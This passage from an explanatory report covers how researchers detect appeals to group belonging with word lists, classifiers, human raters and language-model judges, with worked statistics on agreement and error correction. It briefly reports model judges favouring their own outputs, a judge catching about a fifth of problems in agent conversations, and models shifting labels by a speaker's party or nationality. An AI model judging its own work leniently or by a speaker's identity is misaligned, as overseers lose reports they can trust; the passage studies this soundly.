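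Social pressure may be able to stop people from acting against their group. Ismail White, Chryl Laird and Troy Allen (2014) gave students at a historically Black university money to divide between the campaigns of Barack Obama and his Republican opponent, Mitt Romney. Some could earn money for themselves by giving to Romney, and many did. Fewer took the offer if they expected the student newspaper to publish their names and donations. People answering an anonymous survey don't risk their group's disapproval, so the survey could easily underestimate how much an identity appeal moves people whose neighbors will know how they voted.

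## How do word lists and trained classifiers detect an appeal to belonging?

Researchers running an experiment know which leaflet contains the identity appeal, but parliamentary speeches, Reddit threads and chatbot replies are unlabelled, and there are usually far too many to read. Researchers therefore use programs, most of which are of two kinds. Some count how many of a text's words appear on a list. Others, called *classifiers*, learn from examples that people have labelled and then estimate whether a new text has the same feature.

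### Counting words from a list

The Persuasion Index, the program that Gong and colleagues built to score English text on 15 rhetorical dimensions, divides them into 55 sub-features. The one closest to an appeal to belonging is called "heuristic identity appeals", and it combines four lists:

- national-identity words, such as "nation", "country" and "people"
- bandwagon phrases, such as "everyone" and "all of us"
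- slogans, such as "never forget" and "make America great again"
- authority phrases, such as "according to" and "researchers found"

The program counts the matches in a text and works out r, the number of matches per 100 tokens (a token here is roughly a word). The score is then

1 − e^(−0.5r)

A text with no matches scores 0. Two matches per 100 words give 0.63, and eight give 0.98, so extra matches add little to the score of a text that already has many. Gong and colleagues chose the value 0.5 to suit how often matches occurred in their collections of arguments.

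The following scores for the flood wall example are hand calculations from the paper's formula and example words. The full lists are longer and could match more words.

| Text | Words | Match | r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "People in this town look after their own. Be one of us and vote yes." | 15 | "people" | 6.7 | 0.96 |
| "Ninety people live below the flood wall." | 7 | "people" | 14.3 | 0.999 |
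| "According to the engineers, the wall is sound." | 8 | "according to" | 12.5 | 0.998 |
| "As parents, you will want this wall." | 7 | none | 0 | 0 |
| A speech that mentions "our people" once | 300 | "people" | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Version B, the first text, gets a high score, but a plain statement about how many people live near the wall scores higher, as does a sentence that cites the engineers, because its authority phrases count towards the identity score. The appeal to parents scores zero. The word "people" alone gives a score of 0.96 in a leaflet but only 0.15 in a speech, so scores for very short texts depend heavily on one or two words.

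The phrase in version B that offers membership, "be one of us", may not add to its bandwagon score, because the published bandwagon examples include "all of us" but not "one of us". The words "us", "we" and "our" count toward a different dimension, called engagement. A researcher who looked only at the propaganda dimension would see a still weaker signal, because that score averages bandwagon with two other sub-features. If version B scores zero on those two, its propaganda score is 0.32.

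Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their lists miss irony, implicit framing and arguments that run across several sentences. Negation is also a problem, because the word "people" still counts in "You needn't be one of our people to vote yes", even though the sentence withdraws the threat of exclusion.

With a word list, anyone can see where a score came from. The team used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to suggest additions to the lists, and three annotators checked a sample of 218. They rejected about two thirds of the suggestions that the model had rated low-confidence, so the team dropped all low-confidence suggestions. The finished program doesn't use a generative model, and it always gives the same text the same score.

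#### How well the index has been tested

In one test, an annotator read 20 pairs of texts, each with one text that scored high for propaganda on the index and one that scored low, and judged which had more of it. The annotator agreed with the index on 17 of these pairs, and on 249 of 289 pairs across all 15 dimensions. With only 20 pairs, the true rate of agreement for propaganda could be from about 62 to 97 per cent. The test also covered propaganda as a whole, so a text could have ranked higher because it contained insults, even if it made no appeal to identity.

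Another test split each word list in half at random and scored 1,052 arguments twice, once with each half. If both halves measured the same thing, the two sets of scores should rise and fall together. For identity appeals the correlation was only 0.163, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The usual correction for using half-length lists raises the correlation to about 0.28.

Gong and colleagues also report a much higher correlation of 0.90, but it compares the average scores of 30 sub-features. It shows that both halves agree on which kinds of wording are common in the collection, which is much easier than agreeing on which arguments contain more identity appeals.

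A low correlation between the words on a list means that a text's score depends heavily on which words the researchers happened to include. The list can still be useful, because a writer who says "nation" has no particular reason to say "everyone" as well.

The team also used the 55 sub-features to predict which of two arguments people would find more convincing. The predictions were right 77.5 per cent of the time, and removing the identity sub-feature did not change that figure. The result doesn't show whether identity appeals made little difference to these readers or the lists failed to detect them.

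The index is probably most useful for experiments like those in the previous section. A researcher who wants two leaflets to differ only in their appeal to identity can use the index to check whether they also differ in length, certainty or frightening words.

### Measuring how attached the writer is

Psychologists have used similar lists to measure how strongly people identify with a group. In *Tracking group identity through natural language within groups*, Ashokkumar and Pennebaker (2022) used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program owned by Pennebaker that counts words in categories such as anger, family or the past. They had roughly 870 Americans write for several minutes about their connection to their country, religion or college. The participants then rated statements such as "I am one with America".

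The researchers expected four features of the essays to reveal strong attachment. Two of them, writing more and saying "I" less, did not do so consistently. The other two did, though weakly. People who felt closer to their group used more *affiliation* words, such as "we" and "together", and fewer *cognitive processing* words, such as "think", "because" and "perhaps". Ashokkumar and Pennebaker combined these into an index of "unquestioning affiliation":

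z(affiliation) − z(cognitive processing)

Here z is how many standard deviations a writer is above or below the sample average. A writer one standard deviation above average on affiliation and half a standard deviation below average on cognitive processing would score 1.5.

The index correlated with people's own ratings at between 0.21 and 0.31, so it accounts for at most about a tenth of the differences in those ratings. An undergraduate assistant read 97 of the college essays and guessed how attached each writer was. These guesses correlated much more strongly with the writers' own ratings, at 0.60.

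The index has nevertheless predicted some behaviour. Among 1,512 students who wrote down whatever came into their heads, those with higher scores were more likely to be enrolled at the same university a year later. The index also predicted how long members would stay in Reddit communities for supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, which had about 270,000 people in total.

#### Filling in the blanks

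In *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)*, Wright, An and Ahn (2025) tried to measure the same attachment with less reliance on particular words. *Identity fusion* is a feeling of oneness with a group or cause. They expected people who feel it to write about themselves and the group almost interchangeably.

In the sentence "When the river rises, we lose everything," the program blanks out the group word "we", and a language model trained to fill gaps estimates how likely each first-person singular word would be in its place. If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.04 and "me" 0.0001, the program adds the square roots of these numbers and gets 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21. Using square roots lets small probabilities have more effect on the total. The program averages the results over all the blanks in the text, then blanks out words such as "I" and tests group words in their place.

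If the two averages are a and b, the program combines them as

2ab / (a + b)

This is the *harmonic mean*, which stays low if either number is low. Averages of 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.16, while their ordinary mean is 0.25. Wright and colleagues used it because fusion is supposed to work in both directions. The program also tests whether family words such as "brother" would fit where the writer has named the group. It passes these results, along with the LIWC counts and some output from other language models, to a classifier that estimates the writer's level of fusion.

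Wright and colleagues trained and tested CLIFS on Ashokkumar and Pennebaker's essays, adding some machine-generated essays to the training data. CLIFS sorted writers into low, medium and high fusion with a relative improvement of 11 to 22 per cent over human annotators. Wright and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between the unquestioning affiliation index and people's own ratings of their fusion, and called the index unreliable as a measure of fusion on its own. They also objected that its z-scores depend on who else is in the sample, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare.

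The human-written essays used for CLIFS came from people who were told to write about their country, religion or college. Wright and colleagues say the method needs larger and more varied data.

Neither measure is designed to find an appeal to the reader. A copywriter in another city can write "be one of us" without caring about the town, and a resident who is devoted to it may still write a dry report on the wall's foundations. Text that scores high on unquestioning affiliation does resemble an appeal to belonging made without an argument, since the score rises with words like "together" and falls with words like "because". But researchers validated the score against how writers said they felt, and that comparison has no obvious equivalent when the writer is a language model.

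### Labelling propaganda techniques

Some classifiers are trained to name the technique that a passage uses. Many come from SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams train programs on the same labelled texts. In 2020, Giovanni Da San Martino and colleagues gave the teams news articles in which annotators had marked each passage, or *span*, that used a propaganda technique. One task was to find the spans, and the other was to name the technique used in a given span.

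This output is more specific than a score for a whole document. Given a leaflet, an ideal program would label the words "people in this town look after their own" as *flag-waving*, which means justifying something by appealing to pride in a nation or another group. It would not label the sentence about ninety people living below the wall.

The programs fell well short of this ideal. The best team scored about 0.52 at finding spans, and another scored about 0.62 at naming techniques. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are the harmonic mean of *precision* (the share of the program's labels that are right) and *recall* (the share of the real cases that it finds). Suppose articles contain 120 examples of a technique, and a program marks 100 passages and gets 60 right. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is about 0.55. Anyone who used it to count appeals would get 100,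 which looks close to 120 even though 40 of the labels are wrong and the program missed half the real examples.

Rare techniques are especially hard to detect because a program has few examples to learn from. Bandwagon was so rare in the 2020 articles that the organisers merged it with the separate technique of comparing opponents to Hitler.

GATE Cloud's *Multilingual Persuasion Technique Classifier*, which grew out of an entry to the 2023 competition, recognises 23 techniques in six groups. Flag-waving and "appeal to popularity" belong to the justification group, along with appeals to authority, to values, and to fear or prejudice. The classifier can show which sentences most influenced its decision, but it uses only 512 words of a document, so it will miss an appeal to the nation that appears only in the last paragraph of a long article.

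These labels also divide up persuasion differently from the definitions in the first section. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis used "bandwagon" only for appeals to a shared tie, whereas "appeal to popularity" is about how many people do or believe something. It would therefore cover "most towns on this river have repaired their walls", which doesn't appeal to the reader as a member of a group. Neither competition had a label for offering someone membership or threatening to take it away. A classifier might label "Be one of us" as flag-waving, as an appeal to popularity or as nothing at all, depending on how annotators labeled similar sentences in the training data.

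### Finding group appeals in political speeches

Political scientists look for something narrower, the moments when a politician speaks for or against a particular group. Dausgaard and Hjorth (2024), in *Elite Rhetoric and the Running Tally of Party-Group Linkages*, define a *group appeal* as a favourable or unfavourable reference to a social group. They trained language models to find these appeals in three decades of British House of Commons speeches.

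Detecting an appeal to belonging requires judging whether the speaker mentions a group, and whether the speaker is for it, against it or neutral. A plain word list can't be used to make the second judgement. For example, "Pensioners deserve better" is a positive appeal, "pensioners have had it too good" is a negative one, and "The committee heard from three pensioners" is a neutral mention, but all three contain the same group word.

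Dausgaard and Hjorth compared the results with surveys that asked voters how closely each party looked after the interests of groups such as the elderly or the working class. They estimate that if a party made one extra positive appeal to a group per day for three months, voters' ratings of how well it looked after that group would rise by about 7 points out of 100. Appeals that mentioned a policy had roughly ten times the effect of purely symbolic ones.

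The speeches were not an experiment, so voters could be responding to something other than the words. A party that starts praising pensioners, for example, may also be raising their pensions. Still, the counts do track voters' opinions, which is some evidence that the classifier detects a real feature of the speeches.

Group appeals overlap only partly with appeals to belonging. "Labour will protect pensioners" is a group appeal, but the speaker may not be a pensioner and is not inviting anyone to join a group. "Be one of us" invites the reader to join without naming a group, so a method that starts from the names of groups would probably miss it. Such a method is much better suited to the promises that Dassonneville and her co-authors tested than to version B.

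### Ten social dimensions of language

Minje Choi and colleagues (2020) built the classifiers that come closest to detecting belonging in everyday conversation. They cover ten *social dimensions*, which are things people do for or to each other by talking: knowledge, power, status, trust, support, similarity, identity, fun, conflict and romance. Each dimension has its own classifier, which scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to express that dimension.

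Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, used all of these classifiers except the one for romance to compare human and machine-written arguments. They describe *identity* as a shared sense of belonging to the same group, which is close to the definition a study of belonging needs. But their example, "They are members of their tribe", describes other people's membership and doesn't appeal to the reader's own. A high identity score therefore means that a text probably talks about belonging, but a person still has to check whether the text gives belonging as a reason for the reader to do something.

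An appeal to belonging can also be labeled as a dimension other than identity. "I'm glad to know we agree on this" is their example of similarity, and "I understand your perspective" is their example of trust. Support covers giving someone emotional aid and companionship. A chatbot that wrote "I'm on your side, and I always will be" would be appealing to belonging as the first section defined it, because it offers a relationship, but the message might score higher on support or trust than on identity. Counting only the identity label could therefore miss many of the appeals a chatbot is likely to make.

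#### Where to draw the line

The classifiers give scores, but researchers usually want a yes or a no. Dönmez and Falenska followed an earlier study by Corrado Monti and colleagues and set the cutoff at the 85th percentile. Under this rule, a researcher with 100 comments would label the 15 with the highest identity scores "yes".

The rule treats every dimension equally, even if one classifier tends to give higher scores than another. It also makes the label relative. In a forum about plumbing, the fifteenth-highest identity score might be 0.2, so comments that barely mention a group would get the label. If that score were 0.95, as it might be at a nationalist rally, many obvious appeals would not get it.

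The cutoff also fixes how common each dimension will be in the texts used to set it. If each label goes to the top 15 per cent of comments, the dimensions will be evenly spread whatever people wrote. Dönmez and Falenska found a fairly even spread across human comments and concluded that people favoured no particular strategy, but the method itself may have produced that spread.

They also report that about 23 per cent of human comments had no dimension. If nine labels each went to a random 15 per cent of comments, the share with none would be 0.85⁹, which is also 23 per cent, so the figure probably comes from the cut, not from how people argue. Comparisons between two sets of texts don't have this problem, as long as both use the same cut.

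#### Correcting for length

Longer texts are more likely to be labelled by mistake. Suppose each sentence has a 5 per cent chance of triggering the identity classifier by accident. A three-sentence comment would then have a 14 per cent chance of a false label, and a twenty-sentence comment would have a 64 per cent chance. Monti and colleagues noticed that labels became more common as messages got longer, so they reduced the weight of each label to compensate, and Dönmez and Falenska did the same.

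The Persuasion Index corrects for length differently, by dividing the number of matches by the number of words. This keeps long texts from scoring higher just because they contain more words, but it can give a very short text an extreme score because of a single word, as the flood wall scores show. The choice of correction can therefore change the result when a person's two-line reply is compared with a chatbot's five paragraphs.

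### Which dimensions go with a change of mind

Monti and colleagues (2022) used the social dimensions to study ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a *delta*. The deltas give researchers a large record of arguments that posters said changed their minds.

Such studies usually report an *odds ratio*. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose 30 per cent of the comments that won a delta contain identity, compared with 20 per cent of those that did not. The odds ratio is

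(0.30 / 0.70) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 1.71

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that identity was equally common in both sets. Shares of 30 and 20 per cent give an odds ratio of 1.71, although 30 per cent is only 50 per cent more than 20 per cent, not 71 per cent more. The odds ratio and the ratio of the percentages differ more when a label is very common. If 99 per cent of one set and 90 per cent of another have the label, the odds ratio is 11, but the label is only a tenth more common in the first set.

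An odds ratio also doesn't show how rarely anyone changes their mind. In the ChangeMyView data that Dönmez and Falenska used, 7,254 of 864,890 comments counted as having won a delta, less than 1 per cent. If the invented figures of 30 and 20 per cent applied there, a comment with identity would have a 1.25 per cent chance of a delta, compared with about 0.73 per cent for a comment without it. That difference is one extra delta in about 190 comments, even though the odds ratio may sound impressive.

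Monti and colleagues analysed more than 46,000 posts and 3.5 million comments. Comments that expressed none of the social dimensions were about 77 per cent less likely to change the poster's mind than comments that expressed at least one. Knowledge, similarity and trust were the dimensions most strongly associated with changing the poster's mind. Comments were also more persuasive when they matched the post, such as a combative reply to a combative post.

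Dönmez and Falenska's smaller collection gave partly similar results. Winning comments contained more knowledge and similarity than other comments, but trust was the second rarest dimension in them. Identity did not stand out in either study. This pattern looks more like what Cialdini calls liking than what he calls unity.

The forum is a poor basis for generalising, though, because its users have asked to hear counter-arguments and may feel obliged to reward the comment with the best evidence. They are also mostly anonymous strangers, so a commenter can offer them little membership in a group and cannot exclude them from one.

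The studies are also observational, and people who write knowledgeable comments may be better at arguing in other ways that the classifiers don't measure. A poster may award a delta at the end of a long exchange, so Dönmez and Falenska counted all the winner's earlier comments in that exchange as having changed the poster's mind. A friendly opening remark about a shared home town would count as a success even if the poster was persuaded only by a table of figures three comments later.

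## How reliable are people and language models as judges of such appeals?

Most people would recognise "be one of us and vote yes" as an appeal to belonging, but a word list can miss it and a classifier may mislabel it. Researchers therefore also pay people to label texts using a *rubric*, a set of written questions and definitions. Increasingly, they give the rubric to a language model as well. A model that labels or scores texts this way is called a *model judge*.

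### What a rubric contains

Chen and Eger (2026), in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, wrote a rubric for deciding when an emotional appeal is justified. Each rater read a topic, a short argument and a passage of background information, then answered these questions:

- How far does the background support or oppose the argument, from −3 to +3?
- Which one emotion does the argument mainly seem intended to arouse?
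- How intense is the appeal, from 1 (none) to 5 (very strong)?
- Does that emotion fit the situation?
- Is its strength in proportion to the evidence, and if not, why not?
- Is the appeal acceptable by social and cultural norms?
- Overall, how justified is it?

The possible emotion labels were anger, fear, guilt, hope, pity, pride, "loyalty/solidarity", "other" and "none/unclear". An argument counts as loyalty/solidarity if it "evokes belonging, allegiance, shared identity, or collective commitment". The rubric's example is "We must stand together as one community."

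Each point on a scale has a description, and most questions come with examples. A plain statement that smoking harms the body scores 1 for intensity, while a sentence calling smoking a brutal killer of bodies and families scores 5. Chen and Eger also told raters to ignore whether the argument was persuasive.

A model judge gets similar instructions in its prompt and returns a label and a number. Chen and Eger tested GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, on 236 arguments that people had labelled. Its F1 score for naming the emotion, averaged across the labels, was 0.67 on arguments written by people and 0.77 on arguments written by language models. Chen and Eger expected this gap because machine-written appeals tend to be more explicit. A judge tested only on machine-written text may therefore do worse on a politician's speech.

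### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two raters each read 100 leaflets, and each marks 10 as appeals to belonging. They coincide on 5.

| | Second rater: appeal | Second rater: no appeal |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: appeal | 5 | 5 |
| First rater: no appeal | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 per cent of the leaflets, which sounds impressive. But if each had marked 10 leaflets at random, both would have said "appeal" about 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "no appeal" about 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance alone gives 82 per cent agreement. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

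κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

If two raters each marked half the leaflets, they would be expected to agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, and 90 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. If one rater marked nothing and the other marked ten of 100 leaflets, they would also agree 90 per cent of the time, but kappa would be 0. Raw agreement is therefore least informative for rare features.

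For scales such as intensity, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With the squared weights that Chen and Eger used, a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 3 and 4.

### How far people agreed about emotional appeals

Chen and Eger collected ratings for 1,176 pairs of arguments and background passages. The original texts came from British parliamentary debates in 2025, mostly about war and migration, and from a collection of debate arguments from Wikipedia. A language model had rewritten the argument in half the pairs to add an emotional appeal, and a model had altered the background passage in half the pairs, for example by replacing a United Nations report with an anonymous tweet.

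Chen and Eger used 295 British and American crowdworkers as raters, assigned five to each batch of about 20 pairs, and kept the answers of three. At least two of those three chose the same emotion for 73.5 per cent of the arguments, but all three did so for only 21.7 per cent, and the average kappa was 0.275. At least two agreed on intensity 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 52 per cent expected if three people chose at random from a five-point scale.

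Even these figures overstate how much raters agree, because Chen and Eger dropped the two raters in each batch who agreed least with the others about overall justification. This removes careless raters, but it can also remove people who read an appeal differently because of their background.

Low agreement is normal in this field. Chen and Eger cite an earlier study of emotion labels that had a kappa of 0.30. The label on any single text is therefore not very reliable, though averages over hundreds of texts can still reveal a pattern.

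Raters cared more about whether an appeal suited the evidence than about how strong it was. Chen and Eger compared 893 pairs of arguments that shared the same background but differed in the strength of their appeal. Raters judged the stronger appeal less justified in only 20.7 per cent of pairs. One background passage described lifeboat crews rescuing children with chemical burns from leaked petrol. Raters gave 4 out of 5 to an argument that dangerous sea crossings must stop, but only 1 to an argument that used the same passage to raise fears about the security of every town.

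Appeals were also still rated as somewhat justified when the background did not support the argument, with averages between 2.4 and 2.7 out of 5. For loyalty appeals, the overall rating correlated most strongly with whether the appeal's strength matched the evidence. It had no reliable link with logical support after controlling for the other ratings.

Logic played a weak role partly because Chen and Eger told raters to base their overall judgement on emotional fit, proportion and social acceptability, and did not include logical support among these criteria. Most of the background passages also supported the argument, so raters saw little variation in logical support.

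Models predicted these judgements poorly. The correlation with people's overall ratings was 0.31 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.35 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Pairs of human raters correlated at only 0.39 with each other, which limits how closely any model can match their ratings. But the models did worse than a comparison with 0.39 suggests, because they were predicting a majority label, which is usually less noisy than one person's answer.

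### Correcting a judge's count

Researchers often want to know how common an appeal is in thousands of chatbot replies, which is more than people can read. A language model can label them all, but its errors distort the estimate.

Suppose a judge flags 12 per cent of replies as appeals to belonging. People who checked a sample found that it catches 80 per cent of the real appeals (its recall, here called *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 95 per cent of the other replies (its *specificity*). The flagged share mixes hits with false alarms:

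flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75 ≈ 0.09

The true rate is about 9 per cent, or about 93 real appeals in 1,000 replies. The judge would catch 75 of these and also flag 45 of the other 907 replies, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

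When the appeal is rare, the estimate of its true rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If people checked only 100 replies without an appeal, and the judge correctly found no appeal in 95, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 98 per cent. The true rate could then be anywhere from about 1 to 13 per cent, even if the sensitivity were known exactly.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a careful way to correct for a model judge's errors. Its researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from peer reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and correctly labelled 91 of the other 94 as not similar. They then corrected for both error rates in the results for 65,704 pairs, and included the uncertainty about those rates in their confidence intervals. They still had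 to assume that the rates were the same across the whole collection.

No formula can correct the results of a judge that misses most cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the known problems in conversations with automated agents. It flagged none in one set, where the true rate could have been almost anything. Human readers therefore need to confirm any finding that a chatbot "never" appeals to belonging.

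#### Comparing two models

Correcting a judge's counts for its measured error rates can make a comparison between models less accurate if those rates differ between the models. Suppose models A and B both appeal to belonging in 10 per cent of their replies, and the judge catches 80 per cent of the appeals from each. It wrongly flags 5 per cent of A's other replies but 10 per cent of B's, perhaps because B writes more warmly. In total, the judge flags 12.5 per cent of A's replies and 17 per cent of B's. A researcher who corrects both figures with the error rates measured on A gets 10 per cent for A and 16 per cent for B, which widens the false gap from 4.5 points to 6.

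Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious case in real data, where models judged answers to exam questions from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a combined score (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, barely better than guessing. In such conditions, using the same error rates for both models could lead researchers to conclude with confidence that the less accurate model is the more accurate one.

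Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model. An alternative correction, PPI++, starts from human labels. If people find appeals in 9 per cent of a sample, and the judge flags 11 per cent of that sample but 12 per cent of all replies, the simplest version gives 9 + (12 − 11) = 10 per cent. The full method gives the judge's adjustment less weight when the judge is poor, and it performed better in Fiedler's simulations.

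### Labels that overlap

A judge can apply a rubric consistently and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure, and overlapping labels can reduce it.

Chen and Eger's rubric labels pride/flattery, which covers "positive identity", separately from loyalty/solidarity. The pride/flattery example addresses "responsible citizens like you", which is an identity appeal, so someone who counted only loyalty/solidarity would miss it. Raters also had to choose one emotion per argument. "Nobody who belongs here would let a neighbour's child drown" appeals to both guilt and fear, so two sensible raters could easily label it differently.

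The ratings of justification were also correlated. Correlations between the scores for logical support, emotional fit, proportion and acceptability ranged from 0.52 to 0.73, and a single factor accounted for about 72 per cent of their variation. Raters may have formed a general impression of each appeal and based every score on it, although a well-founded appeal might really be better in all these ways.

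Allowing several labels would help, but it would not settle where pride ends and loyalty begins, which needs a rule and some worked examples.

### Judges that favour their own output

Models used as judges often have similar preferences to the models they judge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether clear yes-or-no questions prevent this. They had 12 models judge code and other outputs that a program could check. On the coding task, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed outputs as those of unrelated models. Its verdicts were right about 97 per cent of the time overall, so this ratio describes a fairly small number of errors.

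Self-preference was less uniform on medical conversations, where the standard was a majority vote of five models. GPT-5 was about 1.5 times as likely to be too generous to itself, but five of the 12 judges were harder on their own answers than on others'. Judges were especially prone to self-preference on questions about faults and about communication. The study did not test a question such as "Does this reply pressure the user by appealing to belonging?", which is about both.

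Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop a model judge from favouring its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced this bias, and the bias remained in seven of the eight judges when the rubric was removed. Judges also favoured other models from their own family.

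Using judges from several model families is better than relying on one. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models was at least as accurate as its members and less biased towards them, though some bias remained. If all the models make the same mistake, such as treating "we're in this together" as ordinary politeness, a vote will not correct it.

### Wording, language and culture

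Small changes to what a judge reads can change its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports an experiment that attached irrelevant labels to texts. Judges favoured a text labelled as new over one labelled as old, and one attributed to an expert over one attributed to an ordinary human, a language model or an unknown source. On a set of creative writing, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 4 per cent. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones, but the test is easy to repeat with a new judge.

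Running the same prompt several times does not reveal this problem. A judge can give the same wrong answer every time.

There is much less evidence about language and culture. Chen and Eger used only English texts and raters from Britain and the United States, and they warn that social acceptability may differ elsewhere. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) calls for more cross-cultural tests of how models treat political parties. Languages also express group membership differently. Indonesian uses *kita* for a "we" that includes the listener and *kami* for a "we" that doesn't, whereas an English reader has to infer which the speaker means. Even if a judge works well on English text, researchers need to check it again against native speakers before using it to compare languages.

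### Whose side the speaker and the rater are on

Raters' own loyalties can affect their judgments. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a study by Hanel and colleagues in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with the same uncontroversial sayings when they thought a politician from their own party had said them. A rater might similarly find "stand with us" warm when an ally says it and menacing when an opponent does.

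Models also respond to the speaker's group. The same paper describes work by Germani and Spitale, who found that four AI systems agreed less with policy statements attributed to "a person from China". In one case, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 per cent to zero. The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government.

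Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer asked ten coders whether 200 statements about immigration were positive, negative or neutral, and randomly attached the names of Austrian parties to the statements. Coders rated statements more positively with the Green Party's name attached and more negatively with that of the far-right Freedom Party. The names of the two centrist parties had no effect.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave the same task to four models from OpenAI and Meta. All four party names changed the models' answers. Under the same statistical method, the Green name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 22 percentage points among people and 46 among the models. A more cautious method gave a 14-point shift for the models, so it is uncertain how much more biased they were than people.

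This may not always be bias. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" is vague, and knowing who wrote it helps a reader work out what it means. Researchers should remove the speaker's name if they want to label only the words, but keep it and recruit raters from more than one side if they want to know what the speaker meant.

### Can a model stand in for the audience?

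Testing leaflets on real voters is slow and expensive, so a campaign or a researcher might ask a language model to play the voter. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this kind of role-play on ChangeMyView, where a delta marks a reply that changed the poster's mind. They took 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had won a delta. They then had eight models play the original poster and label each reply by whether it had changed the poster's view.

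Kappa between the models and the posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models were wrong about 41 to 46 per cent of the replies, compared with about 50 per cent for a coin toss. They agreed with each other more than with people (kappa of 0.19 to 0.55), so polling all eight would not have fixed these errors.

All eight models became harder to persuade when Chen and colleagues prompted them to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same answer under both prompts only 41 per cent of the time.

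The models did get some broad patterns right. Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. But replies with more words such as "we" and "our" were less persuasive to models, while the data showed no clear difference for people. A campaign that relied on simulated voters might therefore drop its appeals to belonging for no good reason.

Models also seemed to underrate emotion. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded people 42 per cent of the time and the models 24 per cent of the time. Only about 60 replies were of this kind, so the figure for people could plausibly be from 29 to 54 per cent.

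The test was hard because the models knew nothing about the posters beyond what they had written. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well other people could predict the same deltas, and a human stranger might have done little better. A poster who gave a reply no delta might also have changed their mind later in the exchange. Still, the results give no reason to replace a real audience with a simulated one, especially in studies of how people respond to "we".

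The same study shows that models are much better at labelling appeals than at predicting whether they will work. GPT-5.1 marked which replies appealed to reason, emotion or credibility. Its agreement (kappa) with two human annotators was 0.57 and 0.74, compared with 0.66 between the annotators.

### The text, the speaker and the reader

Chen and Eger's raters saw only the text of an argument when they chose the emotion it "seems intended to evoke". They did not know what the speaker had intended, and nobody measured what the audience felt, so the labels are best understood as descriptions of the text.

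A leaflet that says "Be one of us and vote yes" gives group membership as a reason to vote. Coders can tell this from the leaflet alone, and kappa shows whether other people using the same rubric would agree. A language model can then label more leaflets, if people check a sample of its labels.

A researcher would need evidence such as the brief, earlier drafts or messages to the campaign to find out whether the copywriter meant to make newcomers afraid of exclusion. The instructions left in the article about President Macron were evidence of this kind. With a language model, the prompt can show what the user wanted. If nobody asked for an appeal to belonging, the researcher can still test whether such appeals become more common when the prompt gives the model a goal, without settling whether a model has intentions.

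Researchers have to ask readers how an appeal makes them feel. A researcher could randomly give townspeople either version B of the leaflet or a plain request to vote yes, ask how included or anxious they felt, and compare lifelong residents with newcomers. Even strong feelings would not show that the leaflet had persuaded anyone. A newcomer might feel threatened with exclusion and vote no out of resentment, so the researcher would also need to measure votes or attitudes.

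## How often do language models appeal to belonging and emotion?

Estimates of how often language models appeal to belonging and emotion depend on what the user wants, whether the prompt asks for persuasion, and which labels the researchers chose. Most of the studies tested models that have since been replaced, and only the study of religious advice below includes models released in 2026.

### Everyday questions

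In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) measured how often models use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to persuade. They took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. One question was why so many more people are developing gluten intolerance when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years. A model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. Five models, all now at least a year old, played the assistant: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3.

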